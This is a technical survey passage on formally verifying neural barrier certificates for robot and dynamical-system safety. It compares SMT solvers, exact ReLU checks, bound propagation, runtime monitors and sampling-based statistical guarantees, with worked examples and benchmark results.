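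A single counterexample gives the learner little information. Suppose the learner in the example above can adjust only the constant c in h = c − x². After the counterexample x = 1, it might lower c from 1 to 0.9, just enough to exclude that state, and the solver would then return x ≈ 0.95. Peruffo, Ahmed and Abate (2020), in *Automated and Formal Synthesis of Neural Barrier Certificates for Dynamical Models*, therefore surround each counterexample with a cloud of random points, move these points in the direction that increases the violation, and give the whole batch to the learner.

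They also design the network to suit the solver. Most of their networks use powers of the neuron's input as activation functions, so the whole network is one polynomial, which Z3 can process. The condition on the edge takes the longest to check because it combines a complicated derivative expression with a very thin region of states, so the program checks it only after the faster conditions have passed.

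Peruffo and colleagues ran the loop on eight mathematical models, using a laptop and no robot. One model, with three state variables, describes an aircraft steering around an obstacle. Starting from 500 samples, the loop trained a ten-neuron network in 20 seconds, and dReal proved the network valid in a hundredth of a second. An earlier method that trained once on a dense grid used about two million samples and took over an hour to train and check.

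Their largest model, with eight state variables, shows the limits of the approach. Its network has two neurons with linear activation, so the certificate is just a flat surface separating the starting states from the unsafe ones. With this same architecture, total solver time rose from 0.2 seconds for four variables to 1.3 seconds for six and 75 seconds for eight.

The group turned the method into a software tool, FOSSIL. Edwards and colleagues describe version 2.0, which can train a controller together with the certificate. It also rounds the network's coefficients before the check, because solvers are slow on numbers with many digits, so the proof applies to the rounded function. On one safety problem with two state variables and a network with two layers of ten neurons, version 2.0 cut the average time from 102 to 14 seconds and raised the success rate over repeated runs from 50% to 100%.

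The networks remained small, with no more than 16 neurons in any layer across all the benchmarks. For a three-variable safety problem with a learned controller and 15 tanh neurons, the loop took 12 seconds on average and succeeded in nine of ten runs. For an eight-variable problem, where the certificate was again linear, it took 52 seconds on average and found no certificate in three of ten runs. Such a failure is not evidence that the system is unsafe, because the loop may have run out of attempts. These tests, too, were purely computational.

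Fixing the controller can also cause a verifier to reject a valid barrier. *Exact Verification of ReLU Neural Control Barrier Functions* (Zhang, Vorobeychik and colleagues, 2023) reports a case from a model of a small aircraft avoiding a tree trunk. dReal rejected a barrier with 32 neurons because, at one state near the edge, the fixed controller made h fall at a rate of 1.30. A command of zero would have made h rise there, so the barrier was valid at that state, and a filter using it would have overruled the controller.

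### ReLU networks, piece by piece

To avoid this problem, Zhang and colleagues check directly whether some allowed command exists. Their method applies to networks whose neurons use the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which outputs max(0, z) for an input z. Each neuron is thus either off, with output zero, or on, in which case it passes its input through unchanged. As long as no neuron switches, the whole network is a linear function plus a constant:

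h(x) = w·x + b.

The state space therefore divides into flat-sided pieces, and on each piece h(x) = w·x + b, with its own constant w and b. The gradient of h on a piece is w, so the condition on the edge of the safe set requires that, at every state in the piece where w·x + b = 0, some allowed u gives w·(f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ 0. If f is linear, g is constant and u is unlimited, a linear program can check this. Otherwise the verifier has to solve a nonlinear optimisation problem.

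Only pieces that the surface h = 0 crosses need this check. Twenty neurons have about a million possible on-off patterns, but most never occur, and in one two-variable example only 13 pieces touched the surface.

Limits on the command make verification harder, because showing that no allowed command works at a state means ruling out infinitely many commands. Zhang and colleagues replace this check with a search for weights that combine the inequalities into a contradiction. In the example with h = 1 − x², the barrier requires u ≤ −1 at x = 1, while the motor limit requires −u ≤ 0.5. Adding the two gives the false statement 0 ≤ −0.5, so no command satisfies both. A solver can search for such a state and such weights at the same time.

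The places where pieces meet need separate treatment, because h has a kink there and no gradient. They make up a vanishingly small share of the state space, but they can decide whether the barrier is valid. Zhang and colleagues give an example with two state variables and unlimited commands:

ẋ₁ = x₁ + u,  ẋ₂ = −x₁ + 5x₂,  h = 1 − |x₁| − |x₂|.

The safe set is a diamond, and four ReLU neurons represent h exactly. On each side of the diamond, some command keeps h from falling, because u moves x₁ and h depends on x₁. At the top corner, (0, 1), however, the right side requires u ≤ −5 and the left side requires u ≥ 5, so no command satisfies both. There x₂ grows at a rate of 5 and u cannot change that rate, so the state leaves through the corner. Random sampling would never reveal this, because the condition holds at every state where h has a gradient, and a random sample lands on a kink with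 probability zero.

Their exact condition for such a meeting place is that some command keeps the state moving within at least one of the adjoining pieces without lowering h. The full check has four steps.

1. Divide the state space into boxes, compute upper and lower limits on h in each, and discard the boxes in which h cannot be zero.
2. In the remaining boxes, list the on-off patterns that could occur and keep those whose piece really touches h = 0.
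3. Check every such piece for overlap with the failure set and for states without a suitable command.
4. Check every combination of pieces that meet on the edge.

On a two-variable benchmark with one layer of 32 neurons, this check took 0.27 seconds and dReal took 1.27. With 64 neurons, it took two seconds, while neither dReal nor Z3 finished within three hours. The largest case, one spacecraft approaching another, had six state variables and three layers of 32 neurons. The edge ran through 207,405 pieces, and the check took almost four hours, mostly to find the pieces.

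### Reducing the number of pieces

The amount of computation depends on the number of pieces at the edge, so it helps to train networks with fewer of them. *SEEV* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2024) adds a penalty to the training loss that groups training states near h = 0 into clusters and penalises differences between the neurons' on-off patterns within each cluster. For a spacecraft barrier with four layers of eight neurons, a strong penalty reduced the number of pieces at the edge from more than 6,000 to 627, and the safe set covered as much of the permitted region as before.

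SEEV also finds the pieces with less computation. It draws a line from a safe state to an unsafe one, and h must pass through zero somewhere on that line. Starting from the piece at that point, it switches one neuron at a time to reach the neighbouring pieces, keeps those where h reaches zero, and repeats from each of those. This avoids dividing an eight-dimensional space into boxes. SEEV then runs easy tests on each piece. If h rises even with a command of zero, for example, the piece needs no further work. SEEV runs the slower optimisation only when these tests fail, and adds any violation it finds to the training data.

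Ren, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates*, published in November 2025, simplify the condition itself for systems whose controller is already fixed. Write the motion as ẋ = f(x), where f changes smoothly enough for the motion to be unique. The safe set is then forward invariant if and only if

w·f(x) ≥ 0 at every state of the edge that lies in the piece,

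for each piece that shares more than a corner or a thin sliver with the edge. At a meeting place, the inequality must hold for all of these pieces together, so there is no need to examine combinations. If ten pieces meet at a point, the 2023 condition can require 1,023 combinations, while this one needs at most ten checks. In the diamond example it gives the right answer at once, because no single value of u at the top corner satisfies both sides.

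Ren and colleagues also question how far the 2023 results can be trusted. The proof requires the optimiser to find the global minimum on each piece, but on nonlinear problems optimisers often return only a local one. This matters less for the spacecraft, whose equations are linear. When the 2023 method fails to prove a barrier valid, the user also does not learn whether the barrier is wrong. Ren and colleagues' program first uses an optimiser to search for a state where w·f(x) is negative, which would refute the certificate. If it finds none, dReal checks each piece, and "unsat" on all of them proves the certificate valid. On 24 test networks, this program proved 17 valid and refuted 7. The 2023 method proved 5, and on the rest it gave no verdict or ran out of memory.

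The following cases are among the largest for each method.

| Method | State variables | Network | Outcome | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, 2023 | 2 | 2 layers of 512 | proved | 10 minutes |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2023 | 6 (spacecraft) | 3 layers of 32 | proved | 3.9 hours |
| SEEV | 6 (spacecraft) | 4 layers of 8 | proved | 60 seconds |
| SEEV | 8 | 4 layers of 16 | proved | 22 seconds |
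| Ren and colleagues | 6 | 1 layer of 20 | proved | 5.5 hours |
| Ren and colleagues | 6 | 2 layers of 12 | refuted | 8.6 hours |

We can't rank the algorithms by these times, because the systems, networks and computers differ, and SEEV's training favours networks that are easy to check. Ren and colleagues compared their method only with the one from 2023. All three groups worked with mathematical models rather than physical robots. The largest model had eight state variables, while quadrotor models usually have 12 or 13. The condition of Ren and colleagues covers only one given controller, so it doesn't show that a filter will always find a suitable command when added to a different controller.

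### Checks while the system runs

A robot visits only a tiny part of its state space, so a proof that covers the whole space requires a lot of unnecessary computation. An alternative is to prove safety for only the next few seconds and repeat the proof as the robot moves, but the solver must then finish each proof within a time limit.

Abate, Bogomolov and colleagues tried this in *Safe Reach Set Computation via Neural Barrier Certificates* (2024) with a simulated car whose state is its position and heading. Every two seconds, the software needs a new certificate that the planned motion will avoid the obstacles. They ran FOSSIL directly on 100 instances, and it produced a valid certificate within two seconds in 78. The run time averaged 12.9 seconds over all 100 instances. One success took 160 seconds, and three instances had no result after 200 seconds.

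They then moved the search offline. FOSSIL produced 5,414 valid certificates for different starting regions, speeds and turn rates, and a second network learned to predict the coefficients of a quadratic certificate from these conditions. This preparation took ten hours. During the drive, the network proposes a certificate and dReal checks it, all in less than 0.7 seconds. The share of instances certified in time rose to 99%. The car relies on a certificate only after dReal has proved it, so a wrong proposal does no harm. If the proof fails, the software tries a more cautious controller, and if that also fails, the car stops.

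To keep the problem small, the software simulates some trajectories and draws a working region around them. The certificate holds only while the car stays inside that region. No physical vehicle was used.

In *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (July 2025) keep one trained ReLU barrier, h, and check it locally during operation. Their monitor needs the limits on the controller's commands but not the controller itself. From the current state, it computes a cone containing every state the system could reach within a chosen time. It checks the barrier only if this cone contains an unsafe state. It then finds where h crosses zero on the way to that state and checks the linear piece of h there, along with the neighbouring pieces inside the cone. A violation triggers a fail-safe manoeuvre.

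The test case was a simulated satellite with six state variables that receives a new command every 0.1 seconds. The monitor took less than 16 milliseconds per step on average when checking up to 20 seconds ahead. One of the barriers had eight layers of 16 neurons, and SEEV did not determine within two hours whether it was valid. The monitor found violations of the barrier condition in 5 of 323 runs when it checked four seconds ahead, and in 164 when it checked 20 seconds ahead. An invalid barrier may therefore satisfy the condition for a few seconds from most starting states.

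The proof that the monitor warns in time requires every check to finish before the next observation, and an average check time of 16 milliseconds does not guarantee that they all will. Checks also take longer near the edge of the safe set, where the cone crosses more pieces. Henzinger and colleagues add that the fail-safe manoeuvre may come too late if the system is already about to leave the safe set when the monitor warns.

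## How does bound propagation check larger networks?

An SMT solver works with a barrier's exact formula, which becomes slow once the formula contains dozens of tanh neurons. Bound propagation replaces that formula with simpler functions guaranteed to lie below or above it, computed layer by layer for a whole region of states at once. These bounds are usually looser than the true ones, so the software has to split the region into smaller pieces to tighten them.

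### Bounds, splits and proofs

Suppose a checker must find the minimum of x − x² for x between 0 and 1. The simplest approach bounds each term separately. Since x is at least 0 and x² is at most 1, the difference is at least −1. The true minimum is 0, but this bound is lower because it combines x = 0 in the first term with x = 1 in the second.

Splitting the interval reduces this error. On [0, 0.5] the same calculation gives 0 − 0.25 = −0.25, and on [0.5, 1] it gives 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, so the lower limit for the whole interval rises to −0.5. With n equal pieces, the limit is −1/n.

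Suppose the checker has to prove that x − x² + 0.1 is never negative. A lower limit of zero or more would prove this for every x in the piece being checked. On the whole interval, the lower limit is −0.9, but this doesn't refute the condition, because the function itself never drops below 0.1 there. To refute the condition, the checker must find an x at which it certainly fails.

A checker that halves only the undecided pieces finishes this proof with six pieces, the smallest next to x = 1, where the margin is small. Without the extra 0.1 it would never finish, because −1/n never reaches zero. Like dReal, the method needs some slack in the condition.

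A tighter bound can also make splitting unnecessary. Between 0 and 1, the curve x² never rises above the line x, so x − x² ≥ x − x = 0, which is the exact minimum. Bounding x² by a line works better here than bounding it by a constant because the line preserves the dependence of both terms on the same x.

### Lines through a network

Linear bound propagation does this for every neuron. If the input of a ReLU neuron lies between l < 0 and u > 0, its output is at least zero and lies below the straight line from zero at l to u at u. Take the small network

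h(x) = 1 + x − ReLU(2x)

for x between −1 and 1. This is 1 − |x|, so its minimum is 0. Term-by-term bounds give 1 − 1 − 2 = −2. The input of the neuron ranges from −2 to 2, and the line above its output works out as x + 1, so h(x) ≥ 1 + x − (x + 1) = 0. For a tanh neuron, the software uses tangents to the curve and lines that join two of its points.

The next layer computes a weighted sum of these outputs. To get a lower limit on the sum, the software replaces each output with its lower line if the weight is positive and its upper line if the weight is negative. After the last layer, it has two linear functions of the state, one below h and one above. A linear function over a box reaches its extremes at corners, and the signs of its coefficients determine which ones.

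*Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) explains how to use a leading tool of this kind for control problems. The tool accepts any function built from supported elementary operations, so a user can combine a network, a controller and a robot's equations in one expression. It checks tens of thousands of regions at once on a graphics processor (GPU) and returns "verified", "falsified" or "unknown". A new technique that discards parts of undecided regions can cut the tool's run time by over 50% on neural certificates of stability, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025).

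### Bounding the barrier condition

Bounds on h are enough to show that the safe set avoids the failure set. The barrier condition is harder to check because the expression that must be nonnegative also contains the gradient of h, the robot's motion and the best allowed command. Vertovec and colleagues construct a linear lower bound on this whole expression over a small region.

The check starts with linear bounds on h, then bounds the gradient of h. By the chain rule, the gradient is a product with one factor per layer, each combining the layer's weights with the slopes of its neurons. For example, a tanh neuron whose input lies between 0 and 1 has a slope between 0.42 and 1. Lines above and below the curve of slope against input give tighter limits than these two constants.

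Multiplying the layers together creates products of two uncertain quantities, which are no longer linear. McCormick relaxation, a technique from 1976, replaces each product with linear bounds. Suppose a lies between 1 and 2, and b between −1 and 3. Then a − 1 and b + 1 are both non-negative, and so is their product. Multiplying out gives

ab ≥ b − a + 1.

The upper ends of the ranges give a second bound in the same way: (2 − a)(3 − b) ≥ 0, so ab ≥ 3a + 2b − 6. Any weighted average of the two bounds is also valid. Vertovec and colleagues weight them equally, which here gives ab ≥ a + 1.5b − 2.5. Their program works from the last layer back to the first and ends with linear bounds on every component of the gradient.

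The robot's equations f and g may contain sines or exponentials, so the program replaces them with their tangent at the centre of the region, plus a guaranteed limit on the error. For an angle θ within 0.1 radians of zero, sin θ differs from θ by less than 0.0005. The error limit comes from a first-order Taylor expansion and shrinks with the square of the region's size. The program then uses McCormick relaxation a second time to bound the product of gradient and motion.

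Each motor raises ḣ the most at one end of its command range. Let v be the effect of one motor on ḣ per unit of command, and let the command range from −0.5 to 0.5. If v lies between 0.4 and 0.6 throughout a region, full positive command adds at least 0.2 to ḣ. If the bounds on v allow either sign, they also allow zero, so the motor might not help at some state in the region. Bounds over a smaller region may be tight enough to determine the sign.

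The regions are simplices, which are triangles for two state variables, tetrahedra for three, and shapes with n + 1 corners for n variables. The program handles each simplex as follows.

1. If the upper bound on h is negative throughout the simplex, the simplex lies outside the safe set and needs no further check.
2. If the simplex lies in the permitted region and the lower bound on the barrier condition is zero or more at every corner, the condition holds throughout the simplex.
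3. If the opposite bounds show that a state in the safe set certainly breaks the condition, or that the safe set overlaps the failure set, the barrier is invalid.
4. Otherwise the simplex is undecided. The program cuts it in two across its longest edge and checks both halves.

The barrier is valid once no undecided simplex remains.

### What the method proved

Vertovec and colleagues tested tanh networks on six mathematical models. Four have no command, so the check for those is of a barrier certificate. Three of these have two state variables, and the fourth, a small aircraft near an obstacle, has three. The other two models have limited commands. One has two state variables, and the other, a cart-pole (a cart that carries a hinged pole), has four. The network column gives the number of neurons in each hidden layer.

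| Model | Network | Time | Regions examined | dReal on the same network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No command | 64, 64 | 1.66 s | 1,432 | 635 s |
| No command | 64, 64 | 5.83 s | 3,554 | 1,820 s |
| No command | 64, 64 | 25.4 s | 25,446 | timed out |
| No command | 128, 256, 128 | 145 s | 9,142 | timed out |
| Two variables, with commands | 64, 64, 8 | 5.86 s | 4,608 | no comparison |
| Cart-pole, with commands | 64, 64 | 2,147 s | 3,026,098 | no comparison |

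The program proved all six networks valid. With the help of a modest GPU, it was more than 300 times faster than dReal on the two networks that both programs could handle. It did most of its splitting where h or the barrier condition was close to zero.

These networks are much larger than those that FOSSIL trained and verified. The exact method of Zhang and colleagues had already handled a larger ReLU network, but it can't handle tanh. All the tests were numerical, and no model had more than four state variables. Checking the cart-pole network took about 15 times as long as checking the much larger 128, 256, 128 network.

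Tighter bounds on the gradient would reduce splitting. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Efficient Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions with Smooth Nonlinear Activations* that existing linear bounds are too conservative for tanh networks. Their method, LightCROWN, derives tighter bounds from the known shape of the activation function.

### Checking during training

The undecided regions also show where a barrier needs more training. Wang, Knoedler and colleagues (2024) alternate between training and checking in *Simultaneous Synthesis and Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions*. After every 20 passes through the training data, their checker divides the state space into boxes and keeps splitting the undecided ones down to a minimum size. The method then adds the centres of any boxes still undecided to the training data. The condition may well hold at some of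 these centres, but the checker could not prove it for the whole box.

They compared this loop with one based on an SMT solver, using a simulated pendulum with two state variables and a network of 36 tanh neurons. A single check took about 15 seconds with either method, but producing each new training point took 1.34 seconds with the SMT solver and 0.004 seconds with the box method. The box-based loop ended with a proof after 20 minutes, while the SMT-based loop reached its limit of 100 rounds after 89 minutes without one.

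Proving the barrier's conditions during training made the safe set slightly smaller. The training loss penalizes any condition that doesn't hold by a small margin, which makes the proof easier but excludes some safe states. As a result, the pendulum's safe set was smaller than the one from a grid solver, though larger than the one from a neural barrier trained from a hand-picked safe region.

The same group also trained a barrier with two layers of 256 neurons for a simulated point robot with four state variables. They used it as a filter while another program learned to steer the robot to a goal. No run with the filter hit an obstacle, but several without it did. The group reports verification results only for the pendulum, so the evidence for this barrier comes from simulated runs rather than a proof.

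### Tighter bounds for ReLU barriers

The Delft checker bounds h, its gradient and the robot's motion separately, then combines the worst values, which loses the connection between them, as in the first calculation for x − x². *Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions with Symbolic Derivative Bounds Propagation* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) keeps part of that connection for ReLU networks. The slope of a ReLU neuron is either 0 or 1, so the limits on the gradient are constants for each box. The limits on the robot's motion remain linear functions of the state. Their product is then a combination of ReLU functions, in effect another small network, so ordinary bound propagation can check it.

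Hu and colleagues fix one command per box, so splitting a box also allows different commands in its two halves. In their example, the command sets a point's acceleration, and the box covers velocities from −0.1 to 0.1. The checker can't prove the condition for the whole box with an acceleration of −1. After splitting the box at zero velocity, it can try +1 in one half and −1 in the other.

The method was tested on trained barriers for three simulated robots. The boxes covering the edge of the safe set came from a grid with 20 cells along each axis, and the score was the share of these boxes that the checker verified within a fixed amount of splitting. The results below are for ordinary training and γ = 0.5.

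| Robot model | State variables | Wang, Knoedler and colleagues | Hu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple car | 3 | 49% | 73% |
| Point robot | 4 | 36% | 40% |
| Drone in a vertical plane | 6 | 32% | 38% |

A barrier with 73% of its edge proved is still only a candidate, because the robot could leave through any of the unproved boxes. Those boxes may contain no violations, though. For the car with γ = 0.1, the method proved 70% of the boxes under the usual limit on splitting. When Hu and colleagues removed the limit, both methods proved all of them within minutes.

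Larger networks were not always harder to check. With ordinary training, the proved share for the car at γ = 0.1 rose from 56% for three layers of eight neurons each to 75% for layers of 64, 128 and 64, probably because the larger network had learned a better barrier. When training concentrated on the worst state near each sample, the share rose to 79% for the small network and fell to 48% for the large one.

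The derivation treats the slope of a ReLU as a step from 0 to 1. It does not cover the kinks, where a barrier can fail, as in the diamond example. A complete proof would have to handle them separately.

### Why state variables cost more than neurons

Adding neurons lengthens the calculation for each region and often loosens the bounds, while adding state variables multiplies the number of regions. Halving a region in every direction produces four pieces with two state variables, 16 with four, and 4,096 with twelve. Wang, Knoedler and colleagues therefore say that the computation their method requires grows exponentially with the number of state variables, although splitting only the undecided regions helps in practice.

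The three million regions in the cart-pole check correspond to a grid with about 42 cells along each of four axes. A common drone model has 12 state variables: three each for position, velocity, orientation and rotation rate. The same resolution along 12 axes would require about 3 × 10¹⁹ regions. At the cart-pole check's speed of roughly 1,400 regions per second, checking them would take more than 600 million years.

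This is an extrapolation, and a checker that splits only where the margin is small might need far fewer regions. Checking only the edge of the safe set also helps, but the edge of a 12-dimensional set still has 11 dimensions. With the 20 cells per axis that Hu and colleagues used, the edge would cross roughly 20¹¹ cells, or 200 trillion.

Legged robots are harder still. The state of a four-legged robot with three motors per leg includes 12 joint angles, six numbers for the body's position and orientation, and a speed for each of these, making 36 variables in total. The speeds also jump when a foot strikes the ground, while the Taylor bounds of Vertovec and colleagues require motion that changes smoothly with the state. Engineers can instead verify a barrier for a reduced-order model, such as a point with a commanded velocity, which has few enough variables to check. The proof then covers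 the point but not whether the legs can follow it.

### An exception for monotone systems

Some systems have a structure that makes most of the checks unnecessary. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour, 2026) certifies systems with thousands of state variables. The method requires a discrete-time system that is monotone, meaning that raising any state variable or command never lowers any variable at the next step. The failure set must also be "upper-closed", meaning that raising a variable of an unsafe state never makes it safe.

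The robot at the wall qualifies if its position is measured as p = −d, which increases towards the wall. A higher position, speed or acceleration never leads to a lower position or speed one step later. When p is above zero, the robot is past the wall's surface, and increasing p or the speed v keeps it there.

Alavi and colleagues prove that such a system is safe exactly when it has a monotone certificate, a function B that never decreases as the state variables increase. Low values of B are safe here. For the robot approaching the wall, p + v²/(2a) is such a function. To show that B stays at or below a threshold δ, the checker divides the state space into boxes and examines two corners of each box.

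1. At the lowest corner, it evaluates B. If the value is above δ, so is B in the rest of the box, and there is nothing to prove.
2. Otherwise, it simulates one step from the highest corner. If B is at most δ afterwards, the same is true for every other state in the box, because each of them ends up no higher.

This check uses only two corners of each box, even in 1,000 dimensions, where a box has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ corners. It needs a simulator but not the equations of motion. In one version of the method, the number of simulator queries grows in proportion to the number of state variables, provided that the starting number of boxes does not depend on the number of variables.

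In the tests, a population model with two variables took 9 queries and 5 seconds, and one with 100 variables took 107 queries and 10 seconds. Two competing methods failed on this model with three or more variables. The largest system was a network of 13,659 coupled oscillators based on a power grid, which took 13,666 queries and 13 minutes. A road traffic model with 1,000 variables took 9 minutes.

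Most robot tasks break these assumptions. If an obstacle stands in the middle of a room, increasing the robot's position can move it from inside the obstacle to free space on the far side, so the failure set is not upper-closed. The method also requires a controller whose command never decreases as the state increases. Constant full braking satisfies this rule for the wall robot, but braking harder as the wall gets closer does not. A controller that keeps a drone level also breaks the rule, because it must answer a tilt in one direction with a push in the other. Alavi and colleagues point out that any system can be embedded in a larger monotone one, but none of their test systems was a robot.

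## What can sampling establish about a barrier?

Checking every region of a 12-variable state space takes far too long, but a computer can evaluate the barrier condition at a single state almost instantly. Millions of these evaluations amount to a proof if an engineer knows how fast the condition can change between samples. Without that knowledge, random samples can still support the weaker and easily misread claim that violations are probably rare.

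### A grid dense enough for a proof

Write q(x) for the slack in the barrier condition at state x:

q(x) = max over u in U of ḣ(x, u) + γh(x).

The condition holds wherever q ≥ 0. Suppose q has Lipschitz constant L, meaning that it changes by at most L per unit of distance. If q ≥ m at every sample and every state lies within m/L of a sample, then the condition holds at every state.

In a grid with spacing s, the states furthest from any grid point are the centres of the cells. With n state variables, a centre lies s√n/2 from the nearest grid points. Setting this distance to at most m/L gives the spacing rule:

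s ≤ 2m/(L√n).

The drifting point from the SMT example moves according to ẋ = x + u with |u| ≤ 0.5. For the barrier h = 0.24 − x² with γ = 1, the slack is |x| − 3x² + 0.24. On the safe set, the slack is smallest at the edge, where it is about 0.0099, and it changes by less than 2 per unit of distance. The samples can therefore be 0.0099 apart. The safe set is 0.98 wide, so about 100 samples are enough to prove the barrier valid.

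That takes little computation because there is only one state variable. With 12 variables, ten points per axis make 10¹² points, and that grid is still very coarse. If each axis has width w, the rule requires a margin of at least 0.17Lw at every sample, and few barriers have that much near the edge. A finer grid with a hundred points per axis would have 10²⁴ points.

Mulagaleti and Del Prete (2025), in *Sample Efficient Certification of Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions*, reduce the count by spreading samples more thinly away from the edge. They work in discrete time, where the condition compares h with its value h⁺ one step later. A robot deep inside the safe set cannot leave in one step, so a coarser check is enough there. With signs changed so that positive h means safe, suppose h⁺ ≥ (1 − α)h + δ at every sample. To prove invariance, it is enough to show that h⁺ ≥ (1 − ᾱ)h at every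 state, for some ᾱ between α and 1. This follows if every state lies within

ε = [δ + (ᾱ − α)h] / [L_h(L_f + 1 − ᾱ)]

of a sample, where L_h and L_f are the Lipschitz constants of h and of the one-step motion. The allowed distance grows with h.

For a model with two state variables and ᾱ = 0.4, uniform sampling would have taken 2,788,210 samples. Dividing the safe set into 32 layers, each with its own spacing, cut this to 273,676, and the check took 15 seconds. However, Mulagaleti and Del Prete estimated L_f from the largest ratio among random pairs of states, which cannot exceed the true constant. If the estimate is too low, the samples may be too far apart for the proof to hold.

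### Counting random samples

Suppose that a fraction p of all states violate the condition, and that an engineer draws N states independently at random. The probability that none of them violates it is (1 − p)^N. If p is 1% or more, this is at most 0.99^N, which first drops below 5% at N = 299. So 299 samples without a violation support the claim that under 1% of states violate the condition, at 95% confidence. For a general limit ε and confidence 1 − β, the number is

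N ≥ ln β / ln(1 − ε),

or roughly ln(1/β)/ε when ε is small.

The number of state variables does not appear in this formula, so 299 samples are enough for two variables or for 12. Raising the confidence to 99.9% increases the number only to 688. Tightening the limit on violations to under one in a million takes far more, about three million samples at 95% confidence.

The 95% means that if 1% or more of the states violate the condition, at most 5% of such tests will miss this. It is not the probability that the barrier is good. The engineer must also finalize the barrier before drawing the samples. States from the training data do not count as samples, because training has already removed violations there.

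Repeated testing weakens the result too. If a training loop tests 20 bad candidates in turn, and each has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. Lowering β to 0.25% for each test keeps that chance below 5%, but raises the number of samples per test from 299 to 597.

### Scenario optimisation and conformal prediction

A trained network usually has some errors left, so a rule that tolerates no violations can force the engineer to accept a very small safe set. Lin and Bansal (2023), in *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, allow a few. They start from DeepReach, a program that trains a network to approximate the Hamilton-Jacobi value function, and treat states as safe if the network's output is above some threshold. They draw N starting states from this set, simulate the learned safety controller from each, and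 count the k runs that reach the failure set. With confidence 1 − β, at most a fraction ε of the set is unsafe if

Σ (i = 0 to k) (N choose i) εⁱ(1 − ε)^(N−i) ≤ β.

The left side is the probability of seeing k or fewer failures if the true fraction were ε. With k = 0 it becomes (1 − ε)^N, as before. A single failure raises the number of samples needed to show that the true fraction is under 1%, at 95% confidence, from 299 to 473.

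Lin and Bansal derive this formula in two ways. One uses scenario optimisation, a method for problems whose solution should satisfy a constraint at every possible state. The method imposes the constraint at only N random states, then bounds the probability that the solution violates it at a new one. Here, each state has a score that is higher the closer its run comes to failure, and the problem is to find a number g that few scores exceed. The program samples N scores, discards the k largest and sets g to the largest that remains. The formula then bounds the fraction of states with scores above g.

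Split conformal prediction gives the same number by ranking scores. If a new state comes from the same distribution as N held-out states, its score is equally likely to take any of the N + 1 places in the ranking. With N = 299, it exceeds the largest held-out score with probability 1/300. If the program discards the k largest held-out scores, the new score exceeds the largest remaining one with probability (k + 1)/(N + 1).

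This probability is an average over all the held-out sets that the engineer might have drawn. The fraction of states with scores below the limit varies from set to set, following a Beta distribution with parameters N − k and k + 1. For N = 299 and k = 0, the fraction has a mean of 99.67% and is at least 99% with 95% confidence. The simple count gives the same 99% bound at the same confidence.

Lin and Bansal prove that this agreement holds in general. The conformal limit is always the largest score left after discarding k, and the Beta distribution leads to the same binomial sum. Split conformal prediction therefore reduces to scenario optimisation, and a check is equally strong under either name.

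Scenario optimisation can also choose several numbers at once, but it then needs more samples. A standard rule, used by Smith, Deglurkar and colleagues (2026), in *From Global to Local*, is

N ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/β) + d)

for d adjustable numbers. *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) applies the idea to the last layer of a neural certificate for systems with random disturbances. The network's output is linear in that layer's weights, so a linear program can choose them. For 65 weights, the rule gives about 13,600 samples for a 1% limit at 95% confidence.

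Lin and Bansal tested their method on a model of three cars that drive at constant speed and avoid each other by steering, with nine state variables. In one test, 731 of 3,684,118 simulated runs failed, so at least 99.979% of the set was safe, with 90% confidence. They then compared thresholds at a much stricter confidence level (β = 10⁻¹⁶). The largest set without failures had a volume of 0.56 and a safety level of 99.999%. Accepting some failures raised the volume to 0.81 and lowered the safety level to 99.974%.

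This trade does not help if the network is poor. For a simulated rocket that had to reach its landing zone without entering no-go zones, no threshold gave a set that was 99.99% safe. Retraining the network on the outcomes of simulated runs made it possible to certify a set with a volume of 0.19.

### Conformal checks during training

*CP-NCBF* (Tayal, Singh and colleagues, March 2025) uses a conformal check to set how cautious a barrier should be. It scores each state by its worst violation of three conditions: h ≥ 0 if the state is labelled safe, h < 0 if it is labelled unsafe, and the filter's command should satisfy the barrier condition. A positive score means that at least one of these fails.

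1. Train the network with a penalty for violations at the training states.
2. Draw random states, compute their scores, and find the limit q̂ that matches the chosen safety level. At 99.9%, about one score in a thousand lies above q̂.
3. If q̂ is zero or negative, stop. Otherwise train again, now penalising every condition that does not hold by a margin of at least q̂, and return to step 2.

A stricter safety level raises q̂ and therefore the margin, which shrinks the safe set. For a simulated drone with six state variables that had to stay inside a fenced area, the safe set was smaller at 99.9% than at 99.5%.

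The paper mainly compares CP-NCBF with an earlier method by the same group, which uses Lipschitz constants and dense sampling. For a simulated car with three state variables, the earlier method trained on 54 million samples, while CP-NCBF used 20,000 and produced a larger safe set at the 99.9% level. Both safe sets avoided the obstacle, but that of an unchecked neural barrier overlapped it. The earlier method was not feasible for the drone, or for an eight-variable model of a four-legged robot and a moving obstacle. CP-NCBF trained on 20,000 and 50,000 samples for these two systems.

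All the tests were simulations with known dynamics. The measured safety rates, averaged over five training runs, were close to the chosen levels. Tayal and colleagues conclude that the barrier and its controller ensure safety with the stated probability. But their theorem bounds only the fraction of states at which the conditions fail, which can differ greatly from the fraction of trajectories that fail.

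### Violating states and failed runs

The drifting point shows how far apart these two fractions can be. No valid barrier for it has a safe set larger than |x| ≤ 0.5. Suppose that training produces the slightly larger candidate

h = 0.2525 − x²,

with a safe set of |x| ≤ 0.5025. With γ = 1, the barrier condition fails only where |x| is between 0.5012 and 0.5025, which is 0.25% of the safe set. A test with 299 random states finds no violation about 48% of the time. It then leads to the conclusion that under 1% of states violate the condition, which is true.

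Suppose the planner always pushes the point outwards at full strength, starting near x = 0. The filter slows the point as h shrinks, but h is still positive at x = 0.5, so the filter lets it pass. After about 5.5 seconds, no allowed command satisfies the barrier condition. Even full force towards zero can no longer stop the drift, and about six seconds later the point leaves the permitted range of |x| ≤ 1. Every run with this planner fails, although 99.75% of the states in the safe set satisfy the condition.

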